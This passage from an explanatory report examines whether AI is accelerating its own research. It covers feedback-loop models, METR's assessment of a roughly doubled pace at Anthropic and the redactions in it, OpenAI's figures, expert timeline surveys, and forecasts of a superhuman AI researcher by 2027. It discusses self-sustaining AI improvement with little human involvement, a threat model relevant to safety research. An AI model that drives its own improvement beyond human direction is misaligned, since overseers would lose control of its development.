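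Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the limited data, software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must keep growing in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the method. This objection to a software explosion is unusually specific, and AI companies could test it with records they already have.

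Data may also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and programming by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research quite well, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. It is harder to use in biology, where an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data could therefore limit what the resulting systems can do in the world even if it did not stop them from improving at AI research.

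Hard-to-automate tasks limit the speed-up in the way Thorstad described, but the limit rises as automation spreads. The maximum speed-up is tenfold when people still do a tenth of the work, and a hundredfold when they do only a hundredth. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which automation could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if it spreads fast enough in both software and hardware research. They add that there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

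Training runs are the clearest example of a process that takes time, since the longest last three months or more. If AI advanced as much in five weeks as it now does in a year, the methods used in a three-month run would be the equivalent of about two and a half years out of date when it finished. Companies could respond by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. There is no direct evidence on how much either approach would help.

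### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

People still do much of the work in AI research, so the condition that r exceed 1 does not yet apply directly. To extend the model to partial automation, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by e%, where e is 1 under full automation. Growth then accelerates if a × e is greater than b, which means that e must exceed 1/r. If r is 1.5, each 1% improvement in software must raise research effort by more than about 0.67%; if r is 1.2, by more than about 0.83%.

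Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition of this kind from a chain of effects. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its links. They call it a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress speeds up while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. One weak link is enough to prevent this, so they too reject Good's inference.

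They then make a rough estimate of whether this condition holds. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. They estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI tools help engineers suggest a gain of around 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The feedback was therefore too weak to sustain the acceleration in September 2026, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

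The difference between the two percentages compounds with each point. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 9% per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and 15% would make it about seven times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation tentative and stress the vast uncertainty in both the data and the model, so the result is better evidence that the loop had not clearly closed than that it was far from closing.

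They also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might rapidly get better at optimising other AI systems without getting much better at most economically valuable work. Software growth in the model would then accelerate, but people outside the companies would notice much less change.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Researchers outside the AI companies have mostly had to rely on published figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an exception. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

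They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI agents. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try the unreleased models themselves. They relied on the company's records of those models.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering everything they had seen, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

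The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three such models between July and October. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two possible explanations for the gap: the scores of Anthropic's earlier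 models were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

METR was confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

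Measures of individual productivity give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was as good and as wordy as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagreed.

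Even a correct figure for individual output would not measure how fast the models improve. A researcher who can prepare ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail. In the growth model, the polls and the count of code estimate R, while the 1.9 estimates the resulting growth rate. A value of a below 1 could explain a large rise in R with a much smaller rise in growth, but so could exaggerated answers in the polls.

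METR also found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had other reservations. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would make the acceleration look too large. Further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

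The public can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, and quotes METR as saying that the full report was about 100 pages long. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but not the evidence itself, and acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should.

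Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

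His argument about other companies has some force, since publishing a method for faster progress would increase the danger that METR was investigating. But Anthropic's public statement in August, that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, understated the acceleration. A second METR report found this by comparing the statement with a private version and other internal data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa adds that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible.

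### OpenAI's smaller increase

On 18 November, two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which includes its own version of the Epoch index. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is an increase of about 17%, much smaller than the increase of about 90% that METR found at Anthropic.

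The baselines explain at least some of the difference. METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own earlier pace, while OpenAI's figure is compared with the pace of the best models from any company. If Anthropic's models had gone from gaining 8 points a year to gaining 16, their pace would have doubled but would still be no faster than OpenAI's. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together fits this explanation, as does its concern that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow.

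The two companies also use different versions of the index, and an in-house version may favour the company that built it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier Anthropic model, raised the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal tests, which would lift its scores above Epoch's independent ones. OpenAI's comparison has a similar weakness. It uses one rate from its own index and another from Epoch's, so a small difference between the scales could account for much of the 17%.

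Unreleased models could widen the gap further, since including them raised METR's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. If OpenAI's figure includes fewer of them, it will lag behind what the company has already achieved. The companies may also really differ, with Anthropic gaining more from using AI in its research or catching up after a slow period. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

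OpenAI's other measurements rose much faster than its index. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents' working time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day. They handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running and serving models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Staff credited people with most of the core ideas in two recent models.

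Part of the gap between the elevenfold increase in agents' working time and the 17% faster rise in the index may be due to a delay, so the gap may be weaker evidence of bottlenecks than it looks. The agents running in October contributed little to a model released in the autumn, and their work will show up in later models. OpenAI had expected some gap to remain. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, said that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures of agent use, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

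### Reading r from a doubled pace

METR's central estimate, if it is right, is evidence against the view that experiments, human judgement or some other scarce input already prevents AI from speeding up AI research. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks may still be correct, but at Anthropic the limit would have to lie beyond a doubling. The estimate provides much less evidence about r.

Software growth could double in either of the cases in the table, so the faster growth alone doesn't show which case holds. Doubling it requires research effort to rise to about 3.2 times its old level if a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and to about 5.7 times if a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. Under full automation, however, growth would keep accelerating at the first company and slow down at the second. If effort stopped rising before full automation, growth would slow at both, because b is positive in both cases.

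The speed-up also took place under conditions that differ from those in the definition of r, which assumes fully automated research on a fixed stock of computers. At Anthropic, people still directed the work, AI mainly assisted them, and computing power kept growing, though no faster than before. If growing computing power had supplied half of the old pace and still supplied the same amount, everything else would have had to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. The improvement due to software could therefore be larger than the headline figure. But the additional computers, which the model leaves out, helped produce that improvement, and a company without them might not repeat it.

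A similar acceleration had happened before AI agents did much research. Epoch AI found that progress on its index became about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, became prominent. Progress then stayed roughly linear at the faster rate. One new method can raise the pace once without starting a cycle in which each gain speeds up the next. The unreleased models in METR's data make a lasting change of trend more plausible than a single jump, but they cover only a few months.

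Estimating r requires relating the growth of software to the growth of the effort behind it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. These cover much of the data needed to estimate r, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of them.

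## What experts forecast, and how they were asked

Until companies publish the data needed to estimate r, most dates for human-level machines will come from asking people what they expect. In 2016 AI researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by 2061, and at the end of 2024 a similar group gave the same chance by 2042. In November 2026 a small team of forecasters said that machines would probably outdo human AI researchers during 2027. The team used a model as well as judgement, and its forecast was about a different kind of machine, so the gap between its date and the others doesn't measure how far experts disagree.

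### The early polls

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes several polls that predate its own. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. Of these, 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, and 25% chose more than fifty. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. More than 80% answered "more than 50 years" or "never", split equally between the two.

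Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have led people to associate the survey with a particular camp. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they should have defined "most". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They named the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or ticked a box marked "never".

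### The main surveys since 2012

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The organisers write to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the third. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, gives the main figures from the fourth survey.

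The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions every month to a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the industry. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from April and May 2026.

| Survey and date | Who answered | Milestone | Forecast |
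|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people in four groups (31%) | Carries out most professions at least as well as a typical human | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 published researchers (21%) | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 published researchers (17%) | Same | 50% by 2059 |
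| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 published researchers (15%) | Same | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 of 19,874 published researchers (10%), with 1,580 analysed | Same | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Experts on a standing panel | Outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

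The first five rows are now mainly of historical interest because they show what people expected before AI agents did much programming. Even the December 2024 answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

The four AI Impacts surveys are the easiest to compare because the organisers kept the questions nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight of those 27 years passed between the two surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change in what researchers expected. More than half of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecasts in this series have not stayed a fixed distance away, unlike the predictions Müller and Bostrom described, which tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever they are made.

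The last two rows are harder to reconcile. The institute's milestone excludes physical work and does not require the machine to be cheaper than people, so it should be easier to reach than AI Impacts'. Yet its panel gave a later year, even though it answered in 2026, after another 16 months of progress. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change than people who publish on AI. The panelists also had to forecast when most of them would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after a machine first met the definition.

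Forecasts about what a panel will say are easy to misread. The institute first reported one such result as the probability of a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. After readers objected, it restored the wording of the original question. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that events most closely match the rapid scenario. An expert could give that answer while being certain that the rapid scenario will not happen, if she expected 23% of the panel to misjudge events.

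### From many answers to one year

Müller and Bostrom took the median of all the 50% years. AI Impacts uses a longer procedure, which *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) divides into two steps. Each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The analyst first fits a smooth curve to each respondent's points, which gives that person's probability for every year, and then combines the curves into one. Both steps require judgement, because many curves fit three points and there are several reasonable ways to combine them.

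AI Impacts combined the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The published 50% year is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. Suppose two of ten respondents are certain the machines will exist by 2030, and the other eight see no chance before 2040. The averaged curve then gives a 20% chance by 2030, although nobody gave an answer close to 20% and the median answer is zero.

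In the 2016 survey, the median answers for the automation of all human labour were 50 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 50% chance, but the averaged curve reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122. Some of this difference may come from how the organisers put the question to different respondents, but averaging tends to have this effect when opinions are far apart. A minority who expect full automation soon bring the 10% year forward, while the 50% year is pushed back by a minority who expect it very late or never.

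The 2023 survey's 10% chance by 2027 may therefore largely reflect a smaller number of researchers who thought an early arrival quite likely, rather than the view of a typical researcher. The difference matters for deciding whether to prepare, because that smaller group could have a good reason that the others have missed, or could all have made the same mistake.

### How widely the answers spread

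Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups and published each group's results separately. One group attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and many of them doubted that progress would be easy. Another attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, and most of them wanted the field to pursue general intelligence directly. The other two were members of a Greek professional association and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

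| Group | Answers | Median 50% year | Mean 50% year | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2092 | 10% | 60% |
| General intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2073 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2097 | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2072 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2081 | 10% | 75% |

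The group medians for the 50% year are within ten years of one another, but people within each group differed far more. The mean for the whole sample is 41 years later than the median because answers could be no earlier than 2012 but as late as 5000. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of both the mean and the median. For the 90% year, 28 people, about one in six, answered "never". Counting those answers as later than any date would move the median 90% year beyond the published 2075.

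The overall median of 2040 also depends on who took part. The general-intelligence group gave 72 of the 170 answers and expected the machines soonest. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050.

Experts' forecasts still varied widely in the 2020s. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). More information about the experts' reasons might reduce the disagreement, but their individual uncertainty would remain even if they all agreed.

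Some of the disagreement in recent polls is about whether existing AI products already count as AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, while 4% thought it impossible. The sample is small, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what AI researchers in general think.

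### What they said about an explosion

A forecast of when human-level machines will arrive doesn't indicate how fast progress would be afterwards, so several surveys included separate questions about that. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that, once high-level machine intelligence existed, a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Thirty years fits Chalmers's "soon after", so the typical respondent thought his third premise probable but a sudden jump unlikely. The most cited authors put the thirty-year probability at 50%.

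In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of human-level machines, and an 80% chance within thirty. These numbers are similar to Müller and Bostrom's, but the question was different. Technology could advance much faster if companies ran millions of machines of ordinary human ability, even if no machine greatly surpassed people.

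The same survey put an explosion argument much like Good's to the respondents. It supposed that AI systems did nearly all research and development, and said that the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents rated the chance that this argument was broadly correct:

| Rating | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
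| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of them considered the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be right. This is compatible with the 80% estimate for thirty years, because a researcher may expect a large acceleration that takes longer than five years. In the 2022 survey the median rating was "about even", a small change from 2016, when half the answers were "about even" or higher and half were "unlikely" or lower.

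By October 2026 many researchers thought that some form of the feedback had begun. In the Cybernews poll, 26% said AI systems could already help create better versions of themselves that could continue the process with little human intervention. Another 21% expected this within two years, and 35% in three to 25 years. This definition applies whether successive gains grow or shrink, so the answers do not show how many respondents expected an explosion.

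Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AI systems would progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, but disagreed about what would follow and when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A sample of 25 is more useful for finding where researchers' expectations differ than for estimating how many hold each view.

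### Forecasts built from a model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes a model with its dates, so a critic can change one assumption and see how the result changes. A survey respondent can name a year without saying how she reached it. Several of the group's members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median years were somewhat later, though many readers took the title as the date they expected.

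In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecast when an *automated coder* would arrive, meaning an AI system so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The simplest method in the paper starts from "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. It assumes that the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

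Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing only the doubling time, to 3.5 months, moves the date to November 2027. A starting uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest possible value, would delay it to spring 2030. An internal Anthropic survey in April had given an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027.

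The full model has more parts. The modelers set the level needed for an automated coder in three ways, using the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, the uplift, and AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the modelers found somewhat encouraging. But all three set the same quantity in the same model, so their agreement doesn't test the model's other assumptions.

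The authors also disagreed with one another. These were their August forecasts for the automated coder, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically possible:

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

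Kokotajlo gave 80% probability to a range of little more than three years, while Lifland's 80% range covered 43 years. Their forecasts therefore differed far more than their medians, which were only two years apart.

### What changed in November

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

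METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason. From its estimates of a doubled pace and AI's share in it, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The new figure puts the acceleration about five months ahead of that scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

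| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
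| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that reach a factor of 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates are close together, but the methods behind them use overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic, so a mistake in that evidence could affect several dates at once. If the true figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, an 80% share would make AI's own contribution a factor of only about 1.2, and the forecasters would have had much less reason to change their minds.

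The February 2027 date also relies on a small and unusual part of the model's output, because it uses only the runs that match METR's report. Before that report, the version of the model with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If that probability was low because of an error in the model, the remaining runs may contain the same error. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only runs that also had a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later, because progress in those runs was growing less quickly.

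They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their forecast is best read as the considered judgement of people who know the evidence well. They used the model to inform that judgement, but it is not an independent measurement of the date.

### The gap between 2050 and 2027

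The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert and the AI Futures Project appear to be 23 years apart, partly because they are for different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher needs to excel at only one kind of work, and it could exist inside a company long before any machine could replace lawyers, accountants and architects.

Lifland and colleagues also forecast a milestone much closer to the institute's. "Top-expert-dominating AI" would be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. That is at least as demanding as outdoing a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, yet the authors' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. An estimate of 65% implies a median no later than 2027, and one of 35% might imply a median a few years later. The choice of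 milestone therefore probably explains only a few of the 23 years.

The true gap is larger because the institute's forecast is conditional. Its median year of 2050 assumes that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. This is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

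Two other differences could explain part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the panel had to allow for laws, wars and anything else that might delay AGI or agreement that it had arrived. The panel also answered about six months before METR's report. But even if the report had led the panel to move its median five years earlier, that median would still be 18 years after 2027. Most of the gap therefore looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will advance and how widely its abilities will spread.

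The institute's superforecasters were among those less convinced of an early arrival. Asked the same question with the same condition, they gave a median year of 2047, only three years before the experts'. They earned their reputations on questions settled within a few years, so their record may be a poor guide to how well they predict events decades away. Still, their answer makes it harder to attribute the panel's late date simply to specialists' attachment to older views of their fields.

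In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought current methods were enough. The November methods mostly extend recent trends, which is reasonable if current methods can lead to AGI. If a breakthrough is necessary, a trend in research uplift cannot show when it will come, although a large number of AIs doing research might find it sooner than people would.

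## How expert forecasts go wrong

AI researchers have published dates for human-level machines that are fifty years apart. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement about the technology. The rest comes from who went into AI research, who answered the survey, and how the questions were worded. Each of these can shift a published date by anywhere from months to decades.

### Who becomes an AI researcher

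People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's forecast as depending partly on what she knows about AI and partly on unrelated factors, such as general optimism. If optimists enter the field more often than pessimists, its members will expect human-level machines sooner than equally well-informed people picked at random. The same selection happens within the field, because researchers who think general intelligence is within reach are more likely to work on it directly.

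AI Impacts estimated the size of this selection bias from a collection of public predictions. The median researcher working on general intelligence was about two decades more optimistic than the median of other AI researchers, who were in turn several decades more optimistic than people outside the field. The bias is probably no larger than these gaps. Expertise may explain part of the difference, and people who stay out of AI may be too pessimistic for the same reason that people who enter it are too optimistic. The samples were also small. Since 2000, the collection had 13 statements from researchers on general intelligence, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from everyone else.

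Later surveys suggest a smaller effect. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median forecast of people from the general-intelligence conferences was only eight to ten years earlier than those of the other three groups. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry gave very similar forecasts. The institute compared these professions in pairs on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. Presumably few economists chose their career because they were hopeful about AI. But these economists had agreed to answer questions about AI every month, so they may be more interested in it than most of their colleagues.

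The bias affects only forecasts that rest on personal judgement. AI Impacts notes that a forecaster can avoid it by following an explicit procedure that others can check, although someone still has to choose the procedure's assumptions.

### Who answers the questionnaire

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), gave a keynote lecture at a conference on the philosophy of AI. When Müller and Bostrom later surveyed the conference's participants, he refused to take part. Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* reproduces his reply from their write-up, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even asking about it was a waste of time.

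One refusal hardly changes a survey's median, but if people who share Dreyfus's view regularly refuse, the survey will miss many who think the machines are far off or impossible, and its median date will be too early. Only seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%. When Emerj, a firm that studies business uses of AI, asked 32 researchers about the singularity, 21% thought it unlikely ever to happen. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and Emerj warned that its sample might also lean towards believers.

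The general-intelligence group made up 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited but 42% of those who answered. Müller and Bostrom thought this was partly because people in the group knew them from conferences the two had organised. Their invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which partly undermined the neutrality they had carefully kept in the questionnaire.

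So many people did not answer that the results could be far from the views of everyone invited. Half of the 170 respondents put the 50% year before 2040. The share of all those invited who expected the machines that soon could be as low as 15%, if every non-respondent would have given a later date, or as high as 85%, if they would all have given an earlier one. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires information about the non-respondents.

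*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of 15%. The organisers paid participants $50 and described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions would have less effect on whether they took part. To see how respondents differed from non-respondents, they then looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

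Most of these characteristics had no significant association with the forecasts, but region did. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the others. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, which would make the published date slightly too late. Among respondents whose region the organisers knew, about 39% had studied in Asia. Raising that share to make up for the missing answers would bring the date forward by less than a year. The regional difference was much larger in 2016. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reported that researchers who had studied in Asia expected a wait of 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected 74.

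The organisers also checked whether enthusiasts had dominated the survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level machines would arrive, so it's unlikely that most had an ideological interest in the subject. Sceptics may still have been less likely to respond than everyone else. Data on employer, region and citation count can't rule this out, because they don't show what a person believes about AI.

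### How the question is worded

In the 2023 survey, some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every *occupation*. Jobs consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. In 2022 the gap was more than a century.

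The two sets of questions differed in more than their wording. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them notice obstacles they would have missed when asked about "every task". It may also have made full automation seem stranger than it is.

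Asking for years instead of probabilities also produced a framing effect. Half the respondents received three probabilities and named a year for each, while the other half received three years and gave a probability for each. In 2023, respondents who named years put the date for reaching a 50% chance of machines that could do every task 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published year of 2047, 24 years away, combines the two. Müller and Bostrom only asked people to name years, which gives earlier dates.

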